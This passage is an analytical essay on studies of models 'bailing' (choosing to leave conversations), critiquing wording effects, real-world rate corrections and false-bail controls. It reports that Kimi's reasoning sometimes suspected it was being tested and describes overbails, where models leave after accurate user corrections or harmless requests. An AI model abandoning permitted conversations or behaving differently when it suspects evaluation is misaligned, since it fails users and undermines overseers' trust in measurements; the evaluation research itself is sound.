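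Kimi's reasoning also sometimes included the suspicion that it was being tested, so the reasoning is a less reliable guide to what the model would do otherwise. (The author wrote that Ensign and colleagues had not looked at any reasoning models, but they had quoted Qwen3-8B's reasoning.) One person did the study, and it covers only the bail prompt. Its results on internal features come from one model, and explanations might affect a model differently when it is deciding whether to call a tool.

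### Whether such answers can be preferences

The Gemma study's author takes the findings as evidence against a welfare interpretation of bailing in this setting. The explanation effect causes bails for reasons unrelated to welfare, and neither the bail feature nor Kimi's reasoning showed signs of discomfort. Ensign and colleagues had viewed answers that depend on wording more favourably, since human preferences are not particularly consistent either.

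Gemma left more often when it had to explain its choice, but this is only weak evidence about whether discomfort is involved, because the same result could occur with or without it. If Gemma had something like discomfort about a harmful request, having to give reasons could make that discomfort count for more in its decision. If it had no such state, writing an explanation could still lead it to conclude that continuing was wrong.

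The bail feature is better evidence, because if discomfort had caused the bails, we would expect the feature to be related to discomfort. However, the author had searched for a feature that changed bailing but not refusal. Discomfort about a harmful request might well affect both, and the search would then have missed it. The passages that activate a feature most are also an imperfect guide to what it does in other contexts.

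Kimi's talk of safety principles is open to a similar doubt. Researchers who distrust a model's reports of distress should be equally careful with its reports that it left for reasons of policy, because training shapes both. Leaving on principle can still express a preference, as it does when a person walks out of a meeting over something they consider wrong, but it doesn't suggest that the model found the conversation painful.

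BailBench consists mostly of harmful requests, where one would most expect a model to reason about rules, and it has no abusive users. The study therefore tested the welfare interpretation where it was least likely to find support, and the result may not apply to conversations with abusive users.

The study gives much stronger reason to doubt that a bail rate measures the amount of discomfort. If one instruction raises the rate from, say, 2% to 8% on the same conversations, researchers can't treat either figure as the amount of discomfort in them without first arguing that one version of the question is the right one to ask.

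Ensign and colleagues' comparison with people is weaker than it may seem, because only their example of question wording resembles what happens to the models. The genetic change they cite influences whether people like coriander, but someone who dislikes it for that reason will dislike it however a waiter asks. The gene explains why people differ from each other, and a medication changes a person over time, but neither makes a person's answer depend on the phrasing.

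Even there, the comparison shows only that a preference can be sensitive to wording. It doesn't show that a model's answers are preferences, since a system with no preferences could be just as sensitive. A pattern that persists when the wording changes would help. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* reports a modest version of this, in which the models' responses changed with the set-up but showed some specific kinds of consistency instead of varying at random.

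The bail experiments contain a more useful hint, because rewording changed how often models left much more than it changed the categories of prompt they left on. One would expect this if a model had a fairly stable ranking of situations and the wording only affected how bad a situation had to be before it left. In its simplest form,

$$\log\frac{P_{iw}}{1-P_{iw}}=a_i+c_w$$

where $P_{iw}$ is the probability of leaving on prompt $i$ under wording $w$. The term $a_i$ depends only on the situation and $c_w$ only on the wording. If a new wording doubles the odds of leaving, a prompt with a 5% bail rate goes to about 9.5%, and one with 20% goes to about 33%. The rates change, but the second prompt still triggers more bails than the first.

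This account is testable, and it fails in places. If swapping the options only added a constant, it would move Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate in the same direction on every prompt, but the model's bias reversed between subsets. Different kinds of exit also produce different patterns. The stable ranking therefore holds at best for rewordings within one kind of exit and one order. An easy test on Gemma would be to check whether requiring an explanation raises the odds by a similar factor in every category. A rise confined to harmful requests would fit better with the idea that writing an explanation leads the model to apply its safety rules.

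Danielle Ensign, the lead author, was surprised by how much the results depended on wording and method. She had expected a desire to leave to be deeply held, since so many bails involve harm and models seem strongly averse to harm. She now suggests that the results may also be inconsistent because different wordings put a model in different internal states, for example by bringing out different personas. If so, a researcher who controlled for the state might find consistent preferences within each one.

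This could be true, but one could explain any two conflicting answers by supposing that the model was in two different states. Researchers can test this explanation only if they can identify the state without relying on the answer they want to explain.

Some recent work on other choices suggests that this is possible. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, and trained linear probes to predict the choices from the models' activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights define a direction in the model's activations. The direction they found tracked the models' preferences as these shifted across a range of prompts and situations, and steering Gemma-3-27B along it changed which task the model chose.

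Part of this carried over between personas. A probe trained on the ordinary helpful assistant also predicted and steered the choices of very different characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the reverse of the assistant's. The probe's direction therefore seems to represent something like what the current character prefers, rather than a fixed list of things the assistant likes. This supports Ensign to the extent that a prompt can change a preference in a way researchers can detect inside the model. It fits less well with the idea that each persona has an entirely separate set of internal preferences.

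Gilg and colleagues studied choices between tasks, and switching from an assistant to an evil character is a much bigger change than replacing "switch to a new interaction" with "end this chat". But their method could test Ensign's explanation directly. Researchers could give a model the same conversation with two wordings of the exit and take the probe reading before the model answers. If the readings differed and predicted the difference in bails, the wording would have changed something like the model's preference. If the readings stayed the same while the bail rate doubled, the wording would more likely have changed only how the model turns that preference into an answer.

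## Real conversations and the correction from 32% to 7%

BailBench can't show how often a model would leave ordinary conversations, so Ensign and colleagues also tested three models on logged ChatGPT conversations. The models bailed in 0.28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the exit method and the dataset. The researchers thought these rates were too high for two reasons, and after correcting for both, they estimated real-world rates of 0.06% to 7%. Both reasons are valid, but the corrections are rough, and the real rate could be higher than 7%.

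### Replaying logged conversations

WildChat contains a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, in exchange for letting researchers collect their chats. Ensign and colleagues kept the 409,938 English conversations and, to limit the cost, ran a quarter of them, about 102,000. ShareGPT contains about 95,000 chats from a website where people shared their ChatGPT logs.

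The tested model answered every user message in every conversation, with the earlier part of the log in its context. In a log with three user messages, it answered the first with nothing before it, the second after reading the first message and ChatGPT's reply, and the third after reading two such exchanges. The researchers did this separately for each kind of exit, and counted a conversation once if the model left at one or more points.

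The method gives researchers real user messages at low cost, but those users were reacting to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT refused a request and the user angrily repeated it, the tested model reads the angry message even if it would have complied the first time. Models sometimes leave when a user keeps insisting after a refusal, so the logs may contain reasons to leave that the tested model's own replies would not have caused. The logs may also lack reasons to leave, because a small model would make mistakes that GPT-4 didn't, and some models leave when users correct them. The measured rate could therefore be too high or too low, and neither correction accounts for this.

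The three models were Gemma-2-2b-it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-32B-0414. Ensign and colleagues chose them because they seemed to understand the bail prompt, came from different developers, and had very different bail rates on BailBench. The wide range of bail rates on real conversations is therefore partly a result of that choice, and it doesn't show how often a typical model would bail.

The paper's text doesn't name the model, exit method or dataset behind either end of the range, and leaves this to a bar chart. It also gives the lower end as 0.28% in one place and 0.29% in another. The 32% probably doesn't come from Qwen with the bail prompt on WildChat, because its 8,319 bails there would be only about 8% of the 102,000 conversations even if each came from a different one.

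The "real-world" rate also depends heavily on who the users are. Sexual content appeared in 43% of those 8,319 bails, and the fish conversations make up another 9%. With 102,000 conversations, the 95% interval around a rate of 8% is only about 0.2 percentage points either way, but that covers only sampling error within WildChat. A product with different users could have a very different rate. Ensign and colleagues found similar relative rates in WildChat and ShareGPT, which makes the comparison between models and exits more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

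### Replies by another model

The replayed logs are cross-model transcripts, meaning that the earlier replies come from a different model than the one being tested. Ensign and colleagues worried that the tested model might imitate ChatGPT. To measure the effect, they gave each BailBench prompt a reply written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, then inserted the bail prompt and let the tested model choose whether to leave. They compared this with the normal procedure, in which the tested model writes the reply itself.

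The other model's reply raised bail rates, sometimes substantially, and the researchers concluded that their estimates of real-world rates might be up to four times too high. They don't have a good explanation for the increase. GPT-4 answered most of the prompts with the same sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," and other models often leave after reading it, though the researchers don't know why. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were fairly diverse and raised bail rates by similar amounts. Imitation doesn't seem to explain the increase either, because a model that imitated GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 should leave about as rarely as they do, and the tested models left much more often. Replies by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, lowered bail rates, although GPT-4o itself leaves more often than the other two. So the effect depends on which other model wrote the reply.

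Part of the effect may come from refusals. When GPT-4 refuses a request that the tested model would have answered, the experiment changes both the author of the reply and whether the conversation contains a refusal. Comparing GPT-4's refusals with the tested model's own would separate these two changes. If both led to the same number of bails, the author wouldn't matter.

This would also affect how well the fourfold figure carries over to real chats, where most requests are less harmful than those in BailBench. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) labelled 450 WildChat conversations for what users wrongly expected a programming assistant to do. ChatGPT explicitly refused at least once in 138 of them (31%), with a share of 36% for GPT-3.5 and 27% for GPT-4. Refusals are probably rarer in WildChat as a whole, because many users in this sample wanted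 something the model couldn't do, such as produce an image. Even in this sample, GPT-4 refused less often than on BailBench, where it refused most of the time.

The BailBench test also differs from the replayed logs in where the other model's reply stands.

| | Replayed logs | Test on BailBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the latest user message | Tested model | GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 |
| Replies to earlier messages | GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 | None |
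| User's requests | Whatever people typed | Mostly harmful |
| Exits | Tool, string and bail prompt | Bail prompt only |

In the logs, the tested model decides whether to leave after its own latest reply, or while writing it. The other model's replies are earlier in the conversation, and at the first user message there are none. A reply immediately before the question may have a stronger effect than one several messages earlier, or a weaker effect than a series of replies. BailBench can't distinguish these possibilities because every prompt is a single message.

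*What drives LLM bail*, the study of Gemma-3-12B that required or forbade explanations, makes the size of the effect more puzzling. It measured where Gemma's attention went as the model chose between the two symbols. Of the attention on the first exchange, about 99% went to the user's harmful prompt and only 1% to the model's reply, which suggests that a different reply would make little difference. But the study measured attention only at the moment of choice, and Gemma could have taken in the reply earlier, while it read the bail prompt. Gemma had also written these replies itself, so the result may not hold for replies by another model.

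*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses a design that would suit this problem better. One model writes every reply except the last, and a second model writes the last. The experiment covers every ordered pair of models and compares scores on the same conversation. It measures question answering and instruction following, but it could measure exits just as well, and the other model's replies would be in the same position as in the logs.

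*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compares three kinds of conversation history: one with the tested model's own replies, one with GPT-5.5's replies, and one with the user's messages but no assistant text. In one part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5's replies helped models keep to earlier constraints, probably by restating them, and the benefit vanished when the text was removed. In another part, the models' own earlier replies caused the problems. Another model's text can therefore help or harm, depending on what it contains. Testing bails under the same three conditions would show whether GPT-4's replies make models more likely to leave or whether the models' own replies make them more likely to stay.

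Researchers could find out which reply leads to a bail by adapting the method in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which replays finished conversations with the user's messages fixed, changes one assistant reply at a time, and includes a control matched for length. If replacing a single refusal with neutral text of the same length removed most of the bails, the refusal would be the likely cause. The effect might also grow as a conversation gets longer. *CONFETTI* (2025), a function-calling benchmark, warns that fixed replies from another source can lead a model to copy their style, which distorts its results on later turns.

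A more direct solution is to replace ChatGPT's replies with the tested model's own. *WildChat-50m* could make this possible for some models, because it extends WildChat with replies from more than 50 open-weight models. But the user's later messages would still respond to what ChatGPT wrote, so the conversation might stop making sense.

### Four times or five

The chart behind the fourfold figure shows percentage increases, which are easy to misread as ratios. If $r_{\text{own}}$ is the bail rate after the model's own reply and $r_{\text{other}}$ the rate after another model's, the chart plots

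$$\frac{r_{\text{other}}-r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{own}}}\times100\%$$

An increase of 400% takes a rate from 1% to 5%, so a bar at 400% means dividing by five. Dividing by four would be right for an increase of 300%, which takes the rate from 1% to 4%. The researchers also plot the raw rates, which are a safer basis for the calculation, and Ensign has made the outputs, data and code public.

A large ratio can also come from a small change. An increase from 0.5% to 2% quadruples a model's rate but adds only 1.5 percentage points. A model that already leaves 30% of the time can't quadruple its rate, so the largest ratio probably comes from a model that seldom leaves, and it may be a poor guide to the model with the 32% rate. If the other model's replies add a few points to that rate instead of multiplying it, the corrected rate would be close to 30%.

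### Taking the question for something else

The other correction removes false bails, in which Qwen misunderstood the bail prompt in one of two ways. These made up 1,852 of its 8,319 bails on WildChat, or 22%.

Besides translating the bail prompt, the model may rephrase it, correct it or make it sound more positive, if the user has been asking for that. The model can also mistake the bail prompt for something the user forgot to include. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a document without attaching it. The model asks for the document, and when the bail prompt arrives next, the model treats it as the document. In either case, the output may contain a leave symbol that the model copied from the bail prompt.

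The effect of copying probably depends on the order of the options. A model that is translating the bail prompt will usually output the first option's symbol first, so listing the leave option first should produce more false bails. If the continue option came first, the same misunderstanding would tend to look like a decision to stay. The researchers would then miss any real bail in that conversation, because they would have no reason to check it.

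Ensign and colleagues first tried asking Qwen to confirm that it wanted to leave. This check caught only 3 of the 1,852 false bails when Qwen had to answer at once, and 166 (9%) when it could reason first. They suggest that a better-worded check might catch more, for instance one answered with "yes" or "no", so that the model doesn't get stuck repeating the same symbol. But a model that mistook the first question for text to translate may well do the same with the confirmation question.

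A classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B worked better, because it answered questions about the conversation instead of taking part in it. To find missing documents, the researchers needed two questions. The first was whether the user had left out information that the assistant needed, but this also flagged messages with typos, such as "hi ther". The second was whether the assistant had just requested missing information, and this flagged far too many cases. The researchers counted a case only when both answers were yes, which worked well enough. For rewriting tasks, they used separate questions about rewording, proofreading and translation, and counted a case if any answer was yes.

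The classifier labels the request, so its output doesn't show whether the model understood the bail prompt. If a model understood the prompt and left because a user wanted it to translate something vile, the classifier would still flag the case as a rewriting task. It would also miss false bails with other causes. Ensign and colleagues say it was sufficient for basic testing but not for use in a product, and they give no error rate for it. The 22% could therefore be somewhat too high or too low, even for Qwen.

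### From 32% to 7%

Dividing by four and keeping 78% of what remains gives

$$0.28\%\div4\times0.78\approx0.055\%,\qquad 32\%\div4\times0.78\approx6.2\%$$

Dividing by 1.22 instead of multiplying by 0.78 gives 0.057% and 6.6%, which round to the published 0.06% and 7%. The researchers may have done this, since they describe the bail-prompt rates as "overestimated by 22%". But if 1,852 of the 8,319 bails are false, 6,467 are real, and the total overestimates the real number by 29%, so multiplying by 0.78 is the right way to remove the false bails.

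The difference between 6.2% and 7% is small compared with the uncertainty in the corrections. Ensign and colleagues apply a factor of four, the largest effect they report, to every combination of model, exit and collection. The next table shows what the 32% becomes under other assumptions.

| Effect of the other model's replies | False share | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the rate by 5 | 22% | 5.0% |
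| Multiply it by 4 | 22% | 6.2% |
| Multiply it by 2 | 22% | 12.5% |
| None | 22% | 25% |
| None | 0% | 32% |

The top of the range is 7% only if the strongest correction applies to the combination with the highest rate. The researchers do describe the correction as "up to" four times, but a reader who sees only the final range could easily take 7% as the highest rate at which any of these models would leave.

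The last row is possible because both corrections come from the bail prompt. Ensign and colleagues list a low rate of false bails as an advantage of the tool and the string, since a model that is translating won't normally call a tool by accident. If the 0.28% came from one of these exits, it makes no sense to remove 22% of it, and dividing by four leaves 0.07%. We also don't know whether GPT-4's replies would make a model more likely to call a tool, because models respond so differently to the three exits.

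Even among results from the bail prompt, the 22% is specific to Qwen on WildChat, because the false share falls as real bails become more common. If a model left 32% of the 102,000 conversations, the same 1,852 false bails would be 6% of its bails. Subtracting an estimated false-positive rate avoids this particular problem, but estimating that rate requires conversations in which the model has no reason to leave.

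Neither correction adds back bails that the scoring missed. A model may forget about the tool in a long conversation, or misread the bail prompt and copy the continue symbol. A fuller calculation would be

$$\text{real rate}=\text{measured rate}\times\frac{1-s}{k\,d}$$

where $s$ is the false share, $k$ is the factor by which the other model's replies raise the rate, and $d$ is the share of real bails that the scoring finds. The published range in effect sets $d$ to 1. If the scoring found only half of them, 6.2% would become about 12.5%. Nobody has measured $d$, and doing so would require some independent way to know that a model wanted to leave.

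### Errors in long conversations

Counting whole conversations makes the bail rate depend on length, and small errors also add up across replies. If each reply has a 1% chance of being wrongly counted as a bail and errors are independent, a model that never bails would still appear to bail in $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%, of ten-reply conversations. Keeping the false-positive rate per conversation at 1% would require a rate per reply of about 0.1%.

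False bails are probably not independent, because a user who wants one paragraph translated often wants the next one translated too. If the errors always occurred together, the model would misread the question at every reply in 1% of conversations and never in the others. The real share of affected conversations should be between 1% and 9.6%.

Because of this clustering, the share of false bails can also differ between replies and conversations. Suppose a model bails in 100 replies, and 22 of those bails are false. If the false bails fall in 22 separate conversations and the 78 real ones fall in 26 conversations with three in each, then 22 of the 48 conversations counted as bails (46%) contain only a false bail. If all 22 instead come from two long translation sessions and each real bail has its own conversation, the share is 2 out of 80 (2.5%). Ensign and colleagues describe their 8,319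 cases as contexts. If several of these come from the same conversation, 22% may be the wrong correction for a rate per conversation. They could avoid this by removing the false bails that the classifier finds and recounting the conversations.

Missed bails distort a count of conversations less, because a model that would leave may have several chances to do so. If the scoring detects each real bail only half the time, but the model would leave at each of the last four replies, the scoring has a 94% chance of detecting at least one. Longer conversations therefore tend to raise the measured rate, since false bails accumulate while later detections partly make up for missed ones.

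Conversation length also changes the effect of another model's replies. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of leaving at each reply when it wrote the earlier replies itself, and a 4% chance when another model wrote them. At the first user message there are no earlier replies, so the chance is 1% either way.

| User messages | Own earlier replies | Another model's earlier replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
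| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 31.4% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 54.4% | 3.0 |

The other model's replies quadruple the chance of a bail each time they appear, but the ratio for whole conversations never reaches four. In short conversations, the first message dilutes the effect because no reply comes before it, and many long conversations would have contained a bail anyway. Dividing the 31.4% by four would give 7.9% instead of the correct 9.6%. The rate for conversations with a single user message needs no correction.

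Researchers could avoid several of these problems by separately reporting the bail rate at real users' first messages. No other model has written anything by that point, so the rate wouldn't need to be divided by the factor of four, and errors wouldn't have had a chance to accumulate. Researchers would still need to remove false bails, and the rate wouldn't cover users who become abusive or repeat themselves later.

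## Harmless prompts as a check on false bails

Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left so many BailBench conversations when given the bail prompt that Ensign and colleagues wanted to rule out a fault in the benchmark. They tried the model on 59 harmless prompts from WildChat, and it kept leaving. Harmless prompts give a model no obvious reason to leave, so they can also help estimate how often a method counts bails by mistake. Dhoot and colleagues later used the 59 prompts as a control. However, the set is small, and Ensign and colleagues had already removed some of the prompts most likely to cause errors.

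### A model that leaves harmless conversations

Hermes left in 349 of 590 outputs (59.15%) when the leave option came first and in 64 of 590 (10.8%) when the continue option did, with ten outputs per prompt. Other models tended to have categories of prompt on which they never bailed. Ensign and colleagues call Hermes a "Bails Georg", after an internet joke about a man who eats so many spiders that he distorts the average.

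The order of the options clearly caused many of these bails, but it is harder to say whether any of them reflected a choice to leave. One explanation that fits the two rates is that Hermes picks the first option 48% of the time regardless of the conversation, and chooses to leave 21% of the remaining harmless conversations. But a model that never considers whether to leave could produce almost the same rates. If 30% of its outputs were unreadable and it picked the first option in 85% of the others, it would appear to leave 59.5% of the time when leaving was listed first and 10.5% when it was listed second. Counting the unreadable outputs would help distinguish these explanations.

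Ensign and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in training the smaller Hermes model. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes models, trained the larger Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B on identical data, and that model does not leave every conversation. The data alone therefore can't explain the behaviour. But the comparison doesn't establish that training went wrong, because the two models also differ in size and in the Llama model they were built from.

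Ensign has also considered that Hermes may not understand the bail prompt, or may not want to exist. A model with a general wish to leave should also use other exits, but Hermes showed no such pattern with the tool or the string. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a small model may overlook an exit in its system prompt and be counted as staying. The effect of order is better evidence against a strong wish to leave, because a model with that wish should pick the leave option wherever it is listed. Misunderstanding therefore seems the most likely explanation.

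One could test this by keeping the format of the bail prompt but asking a question with an obvious answer, such as whether the user wrote in English. If Hermes still favoured the first option, we could learn very little from its answers about leaving.

Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a far more capable model from Anthropic, called the bail tool unusually often on the harmless prompts, which the researchers describe as still unexplained. Judging from its logs, it may have misread the offer to switch to a new interaction. It may have treated the tool as a way to forward the user to someone better suited to answer. Or it may have treated it as a way to clear the context but keep the same user, since it suggested prompts that the user could try next.

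In either case, Claude would have called the tool to help the user rather than to leave. Those calls would be false bails, so the tool may produce them too. Versions of the tool that offer to "end this chat" or "disconnect from this user" are much harder to misread in this way. If the calls disappeared with those wordings, misreading probably caused them.

### The harmless prompts as a control

Dhoot and colleagues ran the same 59 prompts in September 2026 as part of their study of training models to be cautious with resources. They treated the prompts as a control on which a well-behaved model should never bail. As on BailBench, they drew ten outputs per prompt and always put the leave option first. Each figure in the table is the share of clear answers that were bails. The ranges cover the twelve cautious versions of each model.

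| Model | BailBench, before training | Control, before training | BailBench, after training | Control, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22% | 0% | 0.40–0.79% | 0–1.02% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56% | 0% | 0.17–0.46% | 0–0.17% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47% | 0% | 0–0.04% | 0% |

Dhoot and colleagues describe the control rates as essentially zero, but the BailBench rates are also low, and for Qwen3.5-9B the two are almost the same. Its cautious versions left on average 0.58% of the time on BailBench and 0.57% on the harmless control prompts. The increase on BailBench is therefore poor evidence that the training made the model more likely to leave harmful conversations in particular.

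Caution doesn't seem to explain the increase either. Dhoot and colleagues also trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B to be neutral about risk and another to seek it. The neutral version had rates of 0.60% on BailBench and 0.68% on the control, and the risk-seeking one had 0.55% and 0.85%. This kind of training may have made the model slightly less reliable at answering the question, whatever attitude to risk it learned.

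The control result is more reassuring for Qwen3.8-27B. The version with an unrelated persona, the keeper of a small-town mineral museum, bailed 1.53% of the time on BailBench and never on the control's harmless prompts. If its rate on the control had also been 1.53%, the chance of no bails in 590 independent outputs would have been about 1 in 9,000. At least some of its bails therefore seem to depend on the content of the BailBench prompts.

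All of this is based on small counts. The highest control rate, 1.02%, is six bails in 590 outputs, and the published table doesn't show whether they came from six prompts or one. If one odd prompt caused all six, they would be weak evidence about harmless prompts in general.

Scoring also affects such low rates. Dhoot and colleagues left out unclear answers, which never exceeded 1%. But 1% of the 16,300 BailBench outputs is 163, and the original Qwen3.5-9B bailed only about 36 times. If most of the unclear answers were attempts to leave, its rate could have been several times higher.

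When an answer contained both symbols, Dhoot and colleagues scored it by the more frequent one, or by the later one in a tie. This rule can hide false bails. The bail prompt contains each symbol twice, and it ends with the continue symbol when the leave option comes first. A model that translated or copied the entire prompt would therefore count as continuing, but it would count as bailing if the options were swapped.

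### Correcting a measured rate

If researchers know how often a method makes mistakes, they can estimate the true bail rate from the measured one. The usual formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses three numbers:

- The measured rate $m$ is the share of all cases that the method scores as bails.
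- The false-positive rate $f$ is the share of cases with no real bail that the method scores as bails anyway.
- The sensitivity $s$ is the share of real bails that the method finds.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for a language model that grades other models' answers, and the same steps work for exits. If the true rate is $r$, real bails that the method finds make up $sr$ of all cases, and false ones make up $f(1-r)$. Together they give the measured rate:

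$$m=sr+f(1-r)$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

The numerator removes the false bails, and the denominator scales the result up to make up for the missed ones. (Subtracting all of $f$ removes slightly too much, because only cases without a real bail can produce a false positive. The $f$ in the denominator corrects for this.)

In an invented example, two models each have 10,000 conversations, and the method works much worse for one than for the other:

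| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 12% | 4% |
| False-positive rate | 9% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Real bails found | 333 | 353 |
| False bails | 867 | 47 |
| Real bails missed | 37 | 235 |
| Corrected rate | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The corrected rate is $(12-9)/(90-9)$ for A and $(4-0.5)/(60-0.5)$ for B. A's measured rate is three times B's, but B's corrected rate is higher, because most of A's measured bails were false and the method missed 40% of B's real bails.

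The reversal depends on how precisely the error rates are known. If a researcher had estimated A's 9% false-positive rate from 590 independent outputs on harmless prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 6.9% to 11.6%, and A's corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.1%. Since that range includes B's 5.9%, a control of this size couldn't show which model leaves more often.

The corrected rate is negative when the measured rate is below the estimated false-positive rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) rightly calls such a result meaningless as a prevalence. Negative rates are a real risk with small calibration sets. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of specificity (one minus the false-positive rate)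 depended on three labelled examples. Three of the four corrected rates were negative, and the researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did when estimating how often reviewers' comments were similar. This avoids an impossible number, but a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that something never happens. A negative estimate shows that the error rates are too uncertain or don't fit the data.

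The denominator, $s-f$, is Youden's J, which measures how well a method separates the two kinds of case. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. For Hermes with the leave option first, the harmless prompts suggest a false-positive rate of about 59%. Even with perfect sensitivity, J would be only 0.41, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate would become an error of 2.4 points in the corrected rate.

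That work also points out that researchers can reuse one set of error rates for several models if the judge makes the same mistakes with all of them. This may be reasonable when one judge grades every answer, but with a bail prompt each model answers the question about itself, so there is no common judge. Hermes and its larger sibling evidently have different false-positive rates, although they were trained on the same data, and Hermes's own rate differs between the two orders. Each model therefore needs its own estimates for the exit, wording and order in use.

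A corrected rate also needs an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives a procedure that researchers could adapt. Each of its 10,000 rounds resamples whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related, then draws new values for the sensitivity and specificity and recalculates the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For bails, researchers would resample whole prompts or conversations instead.

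### Why sensitivity is hard to know

Harmless prompts provide at least a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, but estimating sensitivity requires cases where a researcher knows that the model wants to leave. Doctors can often compare a quick test with a more reliable one, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's error rates from examples with known answers. But nobody has a reliable way to tell that a model wants to leave apart from asking it or watching what it does, which are the methods being tested.

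People can check the scoring against the model's answers. If a model writes that it would rather stop but omits the leave symbol, a reader can label the answer as a missed bail. These labels give the sensitivity of the scoring, which may be enough to describe what models do. They don't show how often a model that wants to leave says so.

Researchers could also instruct a model to play a character who wants to leave, and see whether it uses the exit. If it did so only 60% of the time, it would probably also miss many chances to act on any wish of its own to leave. A high rate would be less informative, because a model that leaves when instructed to might still not leave without the instruction.

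In *What drives LLM bail*, for example, Gemma-3-12B left more than four times as often when it had to explain its choice as when it was not allowed to. If the higher rate were correct, the version without explanations would have a sensitivity below 25%, and if the lower rate were correct, more than three quarters of the bails with explanations would be false. The correction can't establish which rate is correct, because someone has to decide when the model should bail before calculating the error rates.

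A measured rate of zero is even harder to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge of AI agents that carry out transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper notes that no reweighting of an absent signal can recover the truth. Gemma-4-12B's 0% is similarly ambiguous, since the model may never prefer to leave, or the bail prompt may miss every case in which it does.

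Sensitivity and the measured rate must also refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* combines a sensitivity for patterns of failure with a rate for individual turns, so it treats the result as an order-of-magnitude illustration. The same mistake is easy to make with exits, since a method can be much more sensitive per conversation than per reply.

Researchers who know only the false-positive rate can still calculate a minimum. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so

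$$r\ge\frac{m-f}{1-f}$$

In the invented example, this gives a true rate of at least 3.3% for model A and 3.5% for model B. There is no equally useful maximum, because the true rate could be much higher if the method misses most real bails. The minimums also don't show which model leaves more often, since that depends on how many bails the method misses for each.

### What the 59 prompts can miss

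Ensign and colleagues removed some suspected false bails from the set, along with prompts that might give a model a reason to leave. This suited their purpose, because they wanted to know whether Hermes would leave when there was nothing to object to, and a translation request would have confused the result. The filter is a drawback for anyone using the set to estimate how often false bails occur, because it removes some of the cases they need to count.

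Suppose a model gives a false bail on 5 of 100 harmless prompts. If a researcher removes those five because they look like false bails, the measured false-positive rate falls from 5% to zero, although the method still makes the same mistakes. Researchers should exclude prompts from this control only because of what the user asks, and should decide on the exclusions before seeing any results.

The set is also small. With no bails on 59 independent prompts, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

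$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{3.84}{62.84}\approx6.1\%$$

Counting all 590 outputs as independent would lower this figure to 0.65%, but outputs from the same prompt may be similar, so the effective figure is between the two.

Even 0.65% is higher than any of the four original models' rates on BailBench, so the zeros in the control can't rule out that all of those bails were false. They do suggest that none of the four models behaves like Hermes. Bringing the upper end down to 0.1% would take about 3,800 independent harmless prompts with no bails. WildChat is large enough to supply them, but people would have to check that the prompts are harmless.

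Adding harmless prompts to a control wouldn't help if they weren't the kinds that trigger false bails. On WildChat, 22% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's bails were false, and requests for rewriting and missing documents accounted for these. If 5% of real conversations ask for a translation, and a model falsely bails on 40% of those but nowhere else, its overall false-positive rate is 2%, but a control without translation requests would give 0%, however many prompts it contained.

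The right mixture of harmless prompts depends on which rate needs correcting. A control for WildChat should include translations, forgotten attachments and long conversations about as often as WildChat does. BailBench had no false bails involving translations or missing documents, so omitting those requests matters less there. However, a model might misread the bail prompt more often after a harmful request, and a control made of harmless prompts would not reveal this. For example, the model might treat the bail question as part of the user's scheme and use the leave symbol to reject it.

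The control also doesn't distinguish false bails from real ones, because it depends on the assumption that no model would want to leave a harmless conversation. If a model really did want to leave every conversation, its exits on harmless prompts would all count as errors, and the correction would remove them. This is why the bail rate alone wasn't enough to determine what was happening with Hermes.

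### Real bails that seem unwarranted

Some bails are unwanted but not false. Ensign and colleagues use the term overbail for a model leaving when it shouldn't, for example because leaving is bad for the user. The measurement is still correct in these cases, because the model understood the offer and chose to leave.

| What happens | Does the model choose to leave? | Kind of bail |
|---|---|---|
| It translates the bail prompt, including the leave symbol | No | False bail |
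| It leaves after the user accurately corrects it | Yes | Overbail |
| It leaves after the user mentions writer's block | Yes | Overbail |

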